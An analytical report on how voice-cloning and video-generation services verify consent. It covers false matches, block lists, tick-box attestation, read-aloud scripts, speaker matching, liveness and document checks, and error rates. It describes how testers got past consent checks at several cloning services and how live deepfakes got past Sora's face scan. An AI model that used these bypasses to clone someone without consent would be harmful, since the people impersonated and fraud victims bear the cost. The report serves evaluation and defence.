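In a case like Greene's, a high similarity score may be a false match. When Kato compared clones with one randomly named innocent actor, the false-match rate was 2.8% or 10.1%, depending on the model. For the innocent actor whom the clone most resembled, it was between 8% and 43%. Plaintiffs come forward because a voice sounds like theirs, so the higher range is the better guide. Kato tested different software in a different language, so these rates don't apply to Greene's score, but the selection effect does. A low score doesn't prove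 that a company didn't clone the voice either, since genuine clones often fall below the threshold.

Human listeners can be unreliable too. Kato cites a preliminary experiment by Hayashi and colleagues in which 56% of 798 regular viewers of an online performer judged that the performer's voice and someone else's belonged to the same person. The people most likely to recognise a voice may also be the most likely to mistake another voice for it. Casting records, instructions to actors and logs of training data are probably better evidence of copying and intent than voice comparisons by people or software. But these records don't rebut a claim based on recognition, because a contract with one actor doesn't show that the resulting voice sounds unlike another actor's.

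Kato, the paper's sole author, is an independent researcher who discloses contract work for a text-to-speech company, and the study covers only one language and one profession. The actors also did not agree to let Kato clone them. Kato acknowledges this and refuses to treat their lack of objection as consent, but argues that making a limited number of clones, which nobody would publish or deploy, was proportionate to the aim of protecting performers. This is a reasonable defence of keeping the clones private, but a weaker defence of not asking the actors, because each test cloned between 40 and 120 actors from the main collection, plus 65 freelancers in some cases, and a researcher could have approached that many people through their agencies.

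### Who a block list leaves out

A developer could try to avoid these disputes with a block list of people whom the product will not copy. A list of names can block a prompt that contains a film star's name, but not an uploaded photograph with no name attached. To catch such uploads, the developer needs a reference picture or recording of every protected person and software that compares each upload with all of these references.

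Such a list protects only people whom the system can recognise. It doesn't include the colleague whose voice message a user uploads, or most working narrators and session singers. The Midler rule, the best-known legal rule, covers only widely known voices, so neither it nor the developer's list is likely to protect people who aren't famous.

Adding more names to a block list helps less than one might expect. The English-trained model in Kato's study misidentified about 7% of clips in a collection of 100 actors and about 14% in one of roughly 1,100. The same model confused 17.1% of clips from actors with fewer credits, compared with 12.9% for the rest, so lesser-known performers may get weaker protection even when they are listed. These last two rates measure confusion between actors, so they are only indirect evidence of how often a block list would miss lesser-known performers.

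A long list also blocks people who have done nothing wrong. Kato compared real recordings of the 65 freelancers, who weren't in the reference collection, with the actors who were. The English-trained model matched 48.9% of the clips to an actor, and the Japanese-trained model matched 17.5%. A cloning service with those settings would often refuse to let people copy their own voices, and the actress behind Sky could be one of them.

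Greene alleges that Google had no filter to prevent imitations of him. A filter on users' requests wouldn't have helped, because users never asked for his voice, and the voice he objects to was NotebookLM's default. To catch this kind of resemblance, a developer has to compare its built-in voices with those of real people before release and decide how much similarity is too much.

A developer also could not solve the problem by listing everyone, because that would mean collecting face or voice data from the whole population, mostly from people who have never heard of the product, and getting their consent for that as well. A system can make a reliable comparison for a private person only if that person has supplied a sample, and a service already in contact with them could simply ask whether they agree to the copy.

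## Proof of permission in voice-cloning tools

A cloning service that asks for permission must decide what to accept as proof. A ticked box shows that the user claimed to have permission. A consent statement read aloud shows that a voice spoke particular words, if the software checks them. Comparing the statement with the voice sample to be cloned shows whether the two voices are alike. A human reviewer can also find out who the customer is and what agreement they hold, which can't be learned by comparing recordings.

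### Attestation

An attestation, in which the user ticks a box to say they have permission, tells the service nothing about the person whose voice is being cloned. It can still prompt some honest users to think about permission for the first time, and the company can close the account of someone who lied. If the company keeps the statement, it may also matter in a later dispute. But a tick box won't deter a fraudster who plans to tell a grandmother that her grandson is in jail.

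In March 2025 Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests products, published a test of six voice-cloning products. Brookman (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that the researchers chose companies that offered free or low-cost cloning and represented a range of safeguards. The researchers then tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice with each product, using publicly available audio. According to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, they also read the companies' privacy policies and sent the companies questions, which some didn't answer.

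Four of the six products cloned the voice after the researchers stated, by ticking a box or in a similar way, that they had the legal right to do so. The table combines Brookman's account with prices from NBC Miami.

| Product | Check before cloning, March 2025 | Name or email enough for an account? | Price of a custom clone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ElevenLabs | Attestation | No | $5 |
| Speechify | Attestation | Yes | Free |
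| PlayHT | Attestation | Yes | Free |
| Lovo | Attestation | Yes | Free |
| Descript | Consent statement read aloud | Yes | Free |
| Resemble AI | Audio recorded live | No | $1 |

The six products Consumer Reports selected are too small and deliberate a sample to show what share of the industry relies on attestation, but they do show that proof of consent is separate from proof of the user's identity. ElevenLabs asked for no evidence from the person whose voice was cloned, but a payment can help investigators find a user who lied. Descript asked for a spoken statement but knew almost nothing about who was using the account. Consumer Reports recommended that companies check both, and collect credit card details so that investigators can trace fraudulent audio to a customer. Tracing happens after the harm, and mainly helps if someone notices and reports the fake.

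### Consent statements read aloud

A consent statement is a set text that the depicted person has to record before the service will copy their voice. This requirement excludes most audio taken from the internet, because hardly anyone has said in a podcast or a speech that a particular company may clone their voice. The user therefore needs the depicted person's help or a convincing fake of the recording.

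Michigan Public (2024) reported on researchers who tried to clone the voices of leading politicians in an election year. Three of the tools, Descript, Invideo AI and Veed, required the voice sample to be a specific statement, but the researchers got around this requirement in all three. ElevenLabs relied on blocking the cloning of particular people's voices, which stopped clones of the American and British politicians but not of the continental Europeans.

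About nine months later, the Consumer Reports researchers found a similar weakness in Descript, whose software could not reliably tell a spoken statement from one generated by another cloning tool. Reporters disagreed about how serious this was. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) relayed Consumer Reports' view that users could easily bypass the check, while NBC Miami called it "somewhat effective" because falsifying the statement took a second cloning service. Both descriptions are fair, but the same test included four services that would clone a voice if the user ticked a box. Descript's check was therefore only as strong as the weakest check at any other service its users could reach, and rewording the statement would do little to change that.

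Resemble AI required users to record audio in real time for their first clone, but the product accepted existing audio as if someone were speaking live. Liveness checks are meant to prevent this by testing whether a living person is at the microphone. A Resemble AI spokesperson told NBC that the company had "implemented robust safeguards" against deepfakes and voice impersonation. NBC counted Resemble AI among five products with safeguards that were easy to bypass, whereas Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* criticised only the four that relied on attestation for failing to take basic steps.

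Consumer Reports recommended that the script be unique to each request. This forces an impostor to produce a fake on the spot instead of preparing it in advance. A random sentence would not show that the speaker agreed to anything, so a better script would combine an agreement with unpredictable words, such as "I agree that this company may copy my voice for Anna's audiobook, and today's words are lantern, gravel and eleven."

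### The complaint about Speechify

A script offers no protection if the software doesn't check what the person reads. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2026), a US consumer group, Speechify's software didn't make this check. The group announced on 27 July that it had sent a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, and to state attorneys general. Such a complaint asks regulators to investigate and doesn't establish that its allegations are true.

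In the Consumer Reports test, Speechify asked only for an attestation. Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, later prepared the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026). By then, the company's voice-over product, Speechify Studio, also displayed a script for the speaker to read. The testers opened free and paid accounts and cloned the voice of a private individual and, from a speech, that of Joe Biden.

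The complaint alleges that Speechify Studio accepted a recording that didn't match the script when testers supplied one. It also alleges that the product checked neither the words nor whether anyone was speaking live, and that users who uploaded a file didn't have to read the script. They still had to tick a box and enter a name, but according to the complaint, any name would do. The testers then had the cloned voices and Speechify's ready-made ones read texts based on known scams, such as a grandchild begging for bail money. They also had a clone of Biden's voice repeat the message of the 2024 robocall that told people not to vote. According to the complaint, no filter stopped them.

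The main legal theory rests on section 5(a) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. State consumer-protection laws contain similar rules.

A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The Consumer Federation of America argues that people whose voices are cloned with Speechify can't avoid the injury because they have no dealings with the company. On benefits, it argues that Speechify could make misuse harder and still keep its legitimate customers, because stronger checks are feasible and affordable.

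A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The Consumer Federation of America argues that people who see a script will assume the company is confirming that the speaker consents, and will therefore trust the product more.

The unfairness argument looks stronger than the deception argument. Someone whose voice a stranger cloned never saw the script, so it can't have misled them, and the stranger knew that nobody had given permission. The script could still have misled honest customers who chose Speechify partly for its safeguards, but their loss is small compared with a fraud victim's. Speechify's treatment of famous voices is a better example of deception in the complaint. Speechify Studio required users to confirm that they weren't submitting a celebrity's or politician's voice, while the company's blog promoted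 a "Barack Obama voice simulator" in another of its products. The Consumer Federation of America says it found no sign of a licence from Obama, which doesn't prove that none exists.

It also expects Speechify to invoke section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. It argues that Speechify helps create the audio and can't claim to be merely hosting it, because a user supplies only a short clip and some text, while Speechify's own model produces the speech.

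Consumer Reports had already asked the FTC to use section 5 against cloning companies with weak safeguards. It also asked the agency, in *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down on AI voice*, to resume work on a rule against impersonating individuals.

### Matching the statement to the voice

Checking the words of a consent statement isn't enough by itself. A user could read the statement in their own voice and then upload a colleague's voice message as the sample. The words would be right and a living person would have spoken them, but it would be the wrong person. Speaker matching is meant to catch this. In a typical check:

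1. The user uploads the recordings from which the service will make the clone.
2. The depicted person records the statement, and speech-recognition software confirms the words.
3. A speaker encoder converts the statement into one embedding and the uploaded recordings into another.
4. The software computes the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which serves as the similarity score.
5. If the result is at or above a threshold that the company has chosen, the software treats the two voices as the same person's. Otherwise it refuses the request.

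Real embeddings contain many numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the uploaded recordings produce (3, 4) and the statement produces (4, 3), multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 12 + 12 = 24. Drawn as arrows, both have length 5, and dividing 24 by 5 × 5 gives a similarity of 0.96. If the statement had produced (4, −3) instead, the sum would be 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity would also be 0. With a threshold of 0.45, only the first statement would pass.

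The software can accept a statement recorded by someone other than the depicted person (a false acceptance) or refuse one recorded by the right person (a false rejection), perhaps because they have a cold or are using a different microphone. Raising the threshold for a match reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

Suppose a large service receives 100,000 requests, of which 2,000 (2%) lack permission. At a false-acceptance rate of 5%, it accepts 100 of those 2,000. At a false-rejection rate of 3%, it refuses 2,940 of the 98,000 requests from honest users. Honest users therefore make about three in five of the 4,840 requests it refuses. A company that looks only at customer complaints will be tempted to lower the threshold.

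The 5% rate assumes that impostors read the statement in their own voices. If they all submitted synthetic statements in the depicted person's voice instead, and 60% of these passed, 1,200 of the 2,000 impostors would get through, and the service would still refuse 2,940 honest users. The company could truthfully report its 5% rate and still underestimate the number of unauthorised clones by a factor of 12.

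### Alania-2: a strong check on one kind of clone

Few developers publish error rates for their consent checks. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) do so in *Alania-2* for a Turkish speech system that their company, PatientDesk AI, sells. The system makes two kinds of voice clone. An instant clone uses a recording of 3 to 30 seconds each time it speaks. For a professional clone, the company trains a small add-on to the model on one to five minutes of the person's speech.

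Every user must state that the speaker has consented, and the company records this statement with the voice. For a professional clone, the speaker must also record themselves reading a random sentence on the company's website. The software picks one of roughly three million possible sentences, and the speaker has 15 minutes to read it. Speech recognition must confirm the words, and the reading must match the uploaded recordings with a similarity score of at least 0.45. In a live test, a different speaker's reading scored 0.20, and the system rejected it within three seconds.

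Saygili and colleagues report that this threshold rejects 0.5% of genuine readings and accepts 0.45% of pairs recorded by different people. At those rates, the service in the invented example would pass only 9 unauthorised requests and refuse 490 honest users. But the figures come from only 13 speakers, whose recordings formed 84 same-speaker pairs and 2,460 different-speaker pairs. Since 0.5% of 84 is less than half a pair, the reported rejection rate can't simply be the share of those pairs that the software rejected. Even if the software had accepted all 84, and the pairs were independent, the true rejection rate could plausibly be as high as 3.5%.

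The impostor pairs are also recordings of different people, so the 0.45% doesn't measure how well the check resists clones. Elsewhere in the paper, Alania-2's instant clones score roughly 0.56 to 0.68 on average in most conditions against real recordings of the same speaker. If the consent check uses the same kind of embedding, which seems likely, a typical instant clone would pass the threshold. Other cloning tools face the same problem, because a good clone has to resemble the speaker. The developers partly address it by blocking their own service from generating any consent sentence that is still waiting to be read. They can't stop other services from generating it, although the random wording and the 15-minute limit leave an impostor little time.

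A successful reading is good evidence that the owner of the voice took part. It is weaker evidence that they agreed to a clone, because the sentence is random and the statement of agreement still comes from the user. The company asks for separate consent to the biometric comparison, computes speaker embeddings only in memory, and deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training. These practices protect privacy, but they may leave less evidence if the speaker disputes the clone a year later.

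The only check on an instant clone is the user's own statement, made by ticking a box. Saygili and colleagues say professional clones are treated more strictly because they reproduce a voice more closely, and their measurements partly support this. In one comparison of four speakers, professional clones had an average similarity of 0.77 to the real person and instant clones 0.66. But instant clones, which get the weakest check, also need the least audio. A user is more likely to have ten seconds of a colleague's voice, which is enough for an instant clone, than several clean minutes of it.

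The paper acknowledges this gap, and also that the company doesn't yet watermark its audio and has no specific policy on public figures' voices beyond requiring consent. The developers plan to add live verification for instant clones, but for now it protects people only from the more elaborate kind of cloning.

### Human review of customers

Consumer Reports also suggested that companies consider supervising the cloning themselves, rather than offering a do-it-yourself product, and sign a contract that settles who is liable for misuse. An employee can read the agreement between a studio and a narrator, call the narrator's agent, and ask what the studio wants the voice for. These checks can reveal limits on the permission that a similarity score would not show.

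Reviewers are expensive, though, and documents can be forged. If each case took ten minutes, reviewing all 100,000 requests in the invented example would take almost 17,000 hours, while reviewing only the 4,840 that the software refused would take about 800. Companies could therefore rely on automatic matching for most requests and have people review the refusals. Reviewers could then approve many honest users whom the software had wrongly refused, but they would never see the synthetic statements that had passed.

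A reviewer who deals only with the customer may also never hear from the person being copied. The Consumer Federation of America lists alternatives, including having the voice's owner submit verification from their own account. The colleague in the earlier example would then at least learn that someone wanted to copy their voice, and could refuse. The company would still have to check that the account belonged to the colleague and not to the user under another name.

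### The case for lighter checks

Strong checks work only if the depicted person is available to speak, and much legitimate work happens when that person is not. A studio dubbing a film may have a contract that lets it clone the voice of an actor who is busy on another set. A podcast editor who needs to correct one word may have the host's permission in an email. But the studio could record a consent statement when the actor signs the contract, so the checks are inconvenient mainly for urgent jobs and for people who gave permission before anyone thought to record it.

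A more serious objection is that a spoken check with no exceptions would exclude people who have lost their voices, who have the most to gain from cloning. Gradient Flow includes them among the people cloning can help, and Randy Travis and Jennifer Wexton are two well-known examples. They may be unable to read a statement aloud, or their voice may no longer match their old recordings. They need another way to prove permission, such as a conversation with a human reviewer, but their situation doesn't justify letting everyone else simply tick a box.

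Cost is a reasonable concern for a company that gives clones away or sells them for a few dollars. Each false rejection may also send a customer to a competitor that asks for less proof. The Consumer Federation of America calls basic identity verification affordable, citing a pricing guide from a company that sells it. The three-second rejection in Alania-2 is better evidence that automatic matching needn't be slow, but companies would still have to pay to help people the software wrongly rejects. It is also unclear how much fraud this spending would prevent. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impersonation scams in 2025, according to FTC data cited by the Consumer Federation of America, but that figure includes scams that didn't use AI. NBC Miami noted that there was little research on how often audio scams use AI.

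Fraudsters can also avoid commercial checks by using a freely available model. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, acknowledged that open-source software complicates matters but thought it still worthwhile to push American companies to do better, Claburn reported for The Register. Brookman's testimony to the Senate subcommittee supports her view. He said the culprits used commercially available tools in the vast majority of the cases he described. The people behind the fake Biden robocall used ElevenLabs. In Maryland, a school athletic director reportedly used voice-cloning tools to make it sound as if his principal had made racist remarks, after the two had discussed the director's poor performance at work. An organised gang will probably find a model with no checks, but someone with a personal grudge might give up if every convenient website required the person being cloned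 to read a sentence aloud.

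## Liveness checks and identity verification

A cloning service can ask for more than a spoken statement. It can have people appear on camera, follow instructions and hold up a passport, much as online banks do when someone opens an account. Such checks may support four different claims:

- A live person is at the camera or microphone. A liveness check tests this.
- The person is the one in the photographs or recordings that the software will copy. Testing this takes a comparison of faces or, for a voice, speaker matching.
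- The person has the name on an identity document. The service has to examine the document and compare its portrait with the face on camera.
- The person agrees to this use of their face or voice. The service has to ask.

Suppose a user wants to make a video of a colleague from a profile photo. If the service only asks the user to look into the camera and blink, the user can pass the check without spoofing it, because it only tests for a live person. Adding a passport check doesn't help if the service compares the user's face only with the user's own passport. That comparison identifies the person making the video but provides no evidence that the colleague consented.

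Even a perfect identity check does not show that the person has validly consented. A user's colleague might show the camera a real passport because the user said the company needed new pictures for the staff directory. Or the colleague might know what the video is for and go along with it because the user is their manager. In both cases, the check would correctly identify the colleague without valid consent having been given. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing liveness checks, mentions that people compelled to unlock a device might disguise their features in the hope that the device rejects them. If they comply instead, a liveness check will accept them, as it is designed to.

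A service can also find out whether someone agrees by stating on the screen what the replica is for, asking the person to accept that use, and contacting them again afterwards. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires identity services that federal agencies rely on to follow up in a similar way. After verifying someone, the service must send a notice to a validated address or phone number explaining what to do if the recipient disputes having taken part. The guidelines don't bind cloning companies, but a similar notice would tell the colleague in the staff-directory example about the video. It would also let the other colleague object when the manager isn't in the room, although the pressure may well continue after the recording ends.

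### Checking for a live person

In a passive liveness check, software examines a picture or recording for signs of a fake, such as the edge of a tablet around the face, and the person doesn't have to do anything. In a challenge-response check, the person has to perform an action, such as turning their head, blinking or reading out random numbers. Some phones can provide further evidence by measuring the distance to different parts of the face or by lighting it in a particular way, but a website that receives only a selfie has only the picture to examine.

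Random challenges, such as unpredictable words in a consent script, stop an impostor from using a prepared recording. But they show only that the face on the screen responds in time, not that it belongs to the person at the camera. Software can now transfer a live operator's movements to somebody else's face as they happen, so when the operator turns their head, the fake face turns too.

Turning one's head or reading a random sentence doesn't express agreement, so the service should also ask for agreement. It should do this in the same session as the liveness check, so that an impostor can't combine one person's check with another person's statement.

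### Matching a face to a document

A typical document check has three steps:

1. The person photographs the document during the session. Software looks for signs of forgery and compares the printed details with the machine-readable code.
2. The person takes a selfie, usually with a liveness check.
3. Face-matching software compares the selfie with the portrait on the document.

A consent check must also compare the selfie with the pictures that the user wants to turn into a replica. Voice clones are harder to check because a passport contains no recording of its holder's voice. The service could record the person speaking on camera, then match the face to the passport and the voice to the recordings that the user uploaded. This links the name to the voice only if the face and voice in the video belong to the same person.

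Face matching is the most reliable part of identity verification. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested 16 selfie-matching systems in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, and ten met all its minimum thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Software for checking identity documents did much worse. DHS tested seven systems on genuine IDs from Maryland and California and on forgeries from one of its laboratories. Only one met the thresholds for both accepting genuine documents and rejecting forgeries, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Another rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of forgeries. The worst rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of forgeries.

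NIST allows face-matching software to wrongly match two different people at most once in 10,000 comparisons, but it allows document-checking software to accept up to one forgery in ten. The name is therefore often the least reliable fact that an identity check appears to establish.

### Fakes shown to the camera and fakes fed in behind it

Standards distinguish two classes of attack on these systems by where the fake enters. In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a false face, such as a printed photograph, a silicone mask or a video on a tablet, or plays a false voice to the microphone. In an injection attack, someone replaces the signal between the camera or microphone and the software that analyses it, so the service receives what looks like a live feed of a face that the camera never recorded.

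A company can do well in tests of one class of attack and have no evidence about the other. The ISO/IEC standard covers only attacks at the camera, microphone or other sensor. NIST considers every type of remote identity check, including video calls with a trained employee, vulnerable in some way to injection attacks, which bypass the sensor. Comparing faces doesn't prevent these attacks, because a good fake of the right person will match. Liveness checks provide some protection, since the injected video still has to look live, but NIST doesn't consider them sufficient. It requires services to look for evidence that a real sensor produced the signal and to analyse the images for manipulation. Employees who verify people by video must also make unpredictable requests, such as asking the person to move an object in front of their face.

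*Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), from the European standards body CEN, was the first formal specification for testing defences against injection. It separates how an attacker gets a signal into the system from the fake that the signal contains, and describes defences against each. The distinction is useful because a service that blocks a known injection method might still be unable to recognise a deepfake, and one that recognises many deepfakes might not detect that they bypassed the camera.

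Under the specification, evaluators also rate how hard an attack is. They consider the time, expertise and equipment it takes, how much the attacker must know about the product, and how easily the attacker can obtain the target's face or voice. In a consent check, that last factor almost always favours the attacker, because a user who wants to clone someone already has a picture or recording of them.

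CEN approved the specification provisionally, for an initial three years. An international version, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, is still a working draft. Another European standard for identity checks, ETSI 119 461, already requires providers to test for injection and document the results, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. The experts it cites are particularly worried about scale, because presentation attacks take manual work each time, while someone who has found a way to inject false signals can repeat it in large numbers. They also think manufacturers could build cameras that cryptographically prove where a signal came from, but don't expect this to become mandatory soon.

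### Measuring the errors

ISO/IEC defines two main error rates for liveness checks. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of presentation attacks that the software wrongly accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that it wrongly treats as attacks.

Suppose a laboratory shows a system 200 printed photographs and the system accepts 4. Its APCER for printed photographs is 4 / 200 = 2%. The laboratory then tries 50 silicone masks and the system accepts 20, so its APCER for masks is 40%. Finally, 1,000 real people use the system and it refuses 30, so its BPCER is 3%.

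The standard defines APCER separately for each kind of fake, so a company can't add the attacks together and report that its product accepted 24 out of 250, or 9.6%. An attacker who knows that masks work better than photographs will use a mask. ISO/IEC gives an example with ten kinds of fake. One system catches every example of nine kinds and none of the tenth, for a total of 90%. Another catches 85% of each kind. The second system is safer unless something stops attackers from using the tenth kind.

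A third measure, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), covers the whole system, including the comparison of faces or voices. A mask of a random stranger might pass the liveness check but fail the comparison, so it would count towards the APCER and not the IAPAR. NIST requires an IAPAR below 7% for remote checks.

The figures for genuine users are more reliable than those for attacks. If a laboratory recruits enough people who resemble a product's customers, the product will probably refuse about the same share of new customers as it did in the test. Nobody can assemble a representative sample of fakes, because attackers keep inventing new ones and some testers are better at making them than others. ISO/IEC warns that two laboratories may get different attack error rates for the same product. A low APCER therefore shows only that the software caught the fakes used in that test,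 while a high one shows that at least one kind of fake works.

### What independent tests have found

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE)* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers for NIST. The tests used about 20,000 pictures and videos of attacks, mostly still pictures, and about 21,000 genuine ones. An algorithm set to miss fewer attacks refuses more genuine pictures, a trade-off similar to the one in speaker matching. The researchers therefore measured how many attacks each algorithm missed when it refused 1% of genuine pictures, and how many genuine pictures it refused when it missed 1% of attacks.

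The table gives the lowest error rate of any algorithm on still pictures of people impersonating someone else. Different algorithms were often best at different tasks, so no single product achieved all of these results.

| Kind of fake | Attacks missed, with 1% of genuine pictures refused | Genuine pictures refused, with 1% of attacks missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Printed photo or tablet | 0% | 0.01% |
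| The same, in close-up | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

Ngan and colleagues named only the kinds of fake that several developers' algorithms could detect well. To stop 99% of type 4 attacks, a service would have had to refuse at least a fifth of its genuine users. Many algorithms did better with video than with a single picture, and combining the scores of four good algorithms worked better than the best single algorithm on every kind of impersonation. A service can therefore reduce its errors with existing technology. However, the evaluation did not cover challenge-response checks or injected signals, and it took place in early 2023, before many of the current video generators existed.

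DHS has since tested six active liveness systems, which require the user to do something, and twelve passive ones. In the results, which appeared in March 2026, three of the active systems met at least the minimum standard for catching attacks, but only one of the passive systems did, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

That passive system, from the company Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and refused fewer than 0.5% of genuine users, with a processing time of 2.3 seconds. An active system from Idemia Public Security accepted 3.3% of attacks, refused 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds. Paravision (2026) said its product had beaten the best active system on both security and user experience. It was clearly quicker and more convenient, but another active system in the test accepted no attacks, though it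 refused about 6% of genuine users. The choice between them depends on whether a service is more concerned about refusing genuine users or accepting impostors.

These tests covered presentation attacks, so they are weak evidence of how well a check catches a deepfake that replaces the camera's video feed. The tested products also came from specialist identity companies, and a video generator's own face scan may do better or worse.

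### Reality Defender's test of Sora

OpenAI released its video app Sora on 30 September 2025 with a feature that let people put their likeness in videos and allow others to use it. Users first had to pass a face scan. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, said it had passed the scan within 24 hours while impersonating several chief executives and entertainers. *How We Bypassed Sora 2's Identity Safeguards in Under 24 Hours*, by Colman, who runs the company, describes the test in general terms. The company's researchers used public footage of their targets, from earnings calls and media interviews, to make deepfakes whose faces and voices followed a live operator. Sora accepted the deepfakes after prompting the user to turn their head and say numbers. It also accepted a spoken assurance that the user wasn't impersonating anyone. Colman writes that every attempt succeeded.

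Colman doesn't say how many attempts the researchers made or how many people they impersonated. By contrast, DHS used 1,632 volunteers in its test of selfie matching, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Colman also doesn't make clear whether the researchers showed their deepfakes to a camera or injected them, which matters for fixing the problem.

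Reality Defender has an interest in the result. Colman's account ends by inviting readers to try the company's detector, which he says flagged all the fakes with over 95% confidence. This is weak evidence that the detector is good, because he doesn't report how often it flags real people, and a detector that called every video fake would have caught them all too. The company also has ties to the cloning industry. According to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*, ElevenLabs supplies about a fifth of the training data for Reality Defender's detection software.

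OpenAI did not deny the claim. *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025) quotes a statement to TIME in which a spokesperson said the researchers had "built a sophisticated deepfake system" to try to get past the protections, and that OpenAI was continually strengthening Sora against such misuse. Colman told TIME that any clever tenth-grader could work out which tools his company had used. OpenAI has an interest in making the attack look difficult, and Reality Defender has an interest in making it look easy, so we can't tell which is right without more details.

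The claim is nevertheless credible, mainly because OpenAI had the records of what happened and did not dispute it. If so, Sora's original check could be beaten for at least some well-known people. Without the sample size, nobody can calculate a success rate. The result also doesn't show how the check performed after OpenAI changed it, or how easily someone could impersonate a private person, who may have only a few photos and a voice message to copy rather than hours of interviews. Private people are less likely to have a stranger build an elaborate fake of them, but more likely to have an ex-partner with many videos of them.

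If an identity document had also been required, the researchers would have needed a convincing forgery as well as a convincing face. Given the DHS results on forged documents, this might not have made the check much harder to pass.

### Faces, names and people the checks refuse

Stronger checks require people to hand over more personal information. A person who wants to control copies of their face may first have to give a company a scan of it. NIST requires services to obtain explicit, informed consent before collecting biometric data, the measurements software uses to recognise someone. A service shouldn't treat this consent to the check as consent to a replica. Ostrovsky explains that Sora's scan both provided the data for generating videos and confirmed the user's consent to them. Scanning a face only once is convenient, but the person needs to understand that the scan is also used to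 make a replica.

This data is a risk for as long as the company keeps it, because people can't change their face after a leak as they can a password. But deleting it early, as Alania-2's developers do with recordings, leaves less evidence for a dispute. NIST's rules suggest a way to reduce this conflict. Services must keep a record that the person consented, but they must also publish how long they keep the biometric data, and should normally delete it on request. A cloning company could likewise keep the wording of the agreement, its date and the result of the comparison for years, and delete the face scan much sooner. It could then no longer repeat the comparison, which seems reasonable in most cases.

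Checks also reject some honest people, and combining checks rejects more of them. Suppose a service uses a liveness check that rejects 4.8% of genuine users, as Idemia's did in the DHS test. It also uses face-matching software that rejects 1% and document software that rejects 10%, the highest rates NIST allows. If the errors are independent, about 85% of genuine users would pass all three checks on the first attempt (0.952 × 0.99 × 0.90), and roughly one in seven would fail.

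Those people may not be a random selection. NIST requires that the error rate for any demographic group be no more than 25% higher than for the whole population, and lists sex, age and skin tone as factors to examine. If face matching fails for 0.6% of everyone, it may fail for at most 0.75% of older people. Ngan and colleagues compared how often passive liveness checks refused genuine users of different races and sexes. They found no consistent pattern across algorithms, though individual algorithms did refuse some groups more often than others. The lack of an overall pattern therefore doesn't show that a particular supplier's product is fair.

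Neither NIST's list nor that comparison covers disability. Someone who is paralysed may be unable to turn their head, and people who have lost their voices can't read numbers aloud, just as they can't record a spoken consent statement. NIST recommends providing trusted referees to help applicants when the normal process doesn't work for them. Services can also accept a reference from somebody who knows the applicant. These arrangements cost money and give impostors another person to deceive or bribe, so NIST requires training for referees and controls against collusion by staff.

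Users lose anonymity even when the system verifies them correctly. Fred Heiding, a research fellow at Harvard, told Ostrovsky that requiring users of services like Sora to sign in with verified identification would be promising, because the authorities could then trace illegal behaviour. He acknowledged that people in the West value anonymity, but said that "anonymity has a cost" because it makes rules very hard to enforce.

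Heiding's argument concerns accountability, which is a good reason to identify the person who operates the tool but a weaker reason to identify the person whose face or voice it copies. For consent, the person who agrees must be the person in the source material, and a company can test that without learning anyone's name. A performer who works under a pseudonym could scan their face, match it to their own videos and agree to a replica without showing a passport. Asking every depicted person for an identity document would put the names of many people who aren't customers into the company's files, next to scans of their faces. The name matters when somebody else has signed a contract on the person's behalf or when two people claim the same voice, and a company could wait until then to ask for it.

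## Opt-in likeness features in video generators

An opt-in likeness feature lets a person record their face and voice once, so that a video generator can put them in any number of later videos. A person who lets others use their likeness gives standing permission, which covers many later uses in advance. The scope of that permission depends on who may use the likeness, for what content and for how long. A face scan can show that the right person agreed, but it doesn't set any of these limits.

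### Sora's cameos

OpenAI called Sora's likeness feature "cameo" at the app's launch in September 2025 and later renamed it "characters". After recording themselves, users chose who else could put them in videos:

- Only me
- People I approve
- Mutuals, meaning accounts that followed the user and that the user followed back
- Everyone

According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), users could revoke access to their likeness at any time, see every video that contained it, including other people's unpublished drafts, and delete or report any of them. This was an advantage over notice and takedown, but it worked best for people who shared their likeness with a few friends, because someone who appeared in 1,000 ten-second videos a day would need almost three hours a day to watch them all.

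The "mutuals" setting may have been broader than it looked, because the group could grow after the user chose it. A user who followed a stranger back for their cooking videos would also have let that stranger use the user's likeness in a video, probably without thinking about it.

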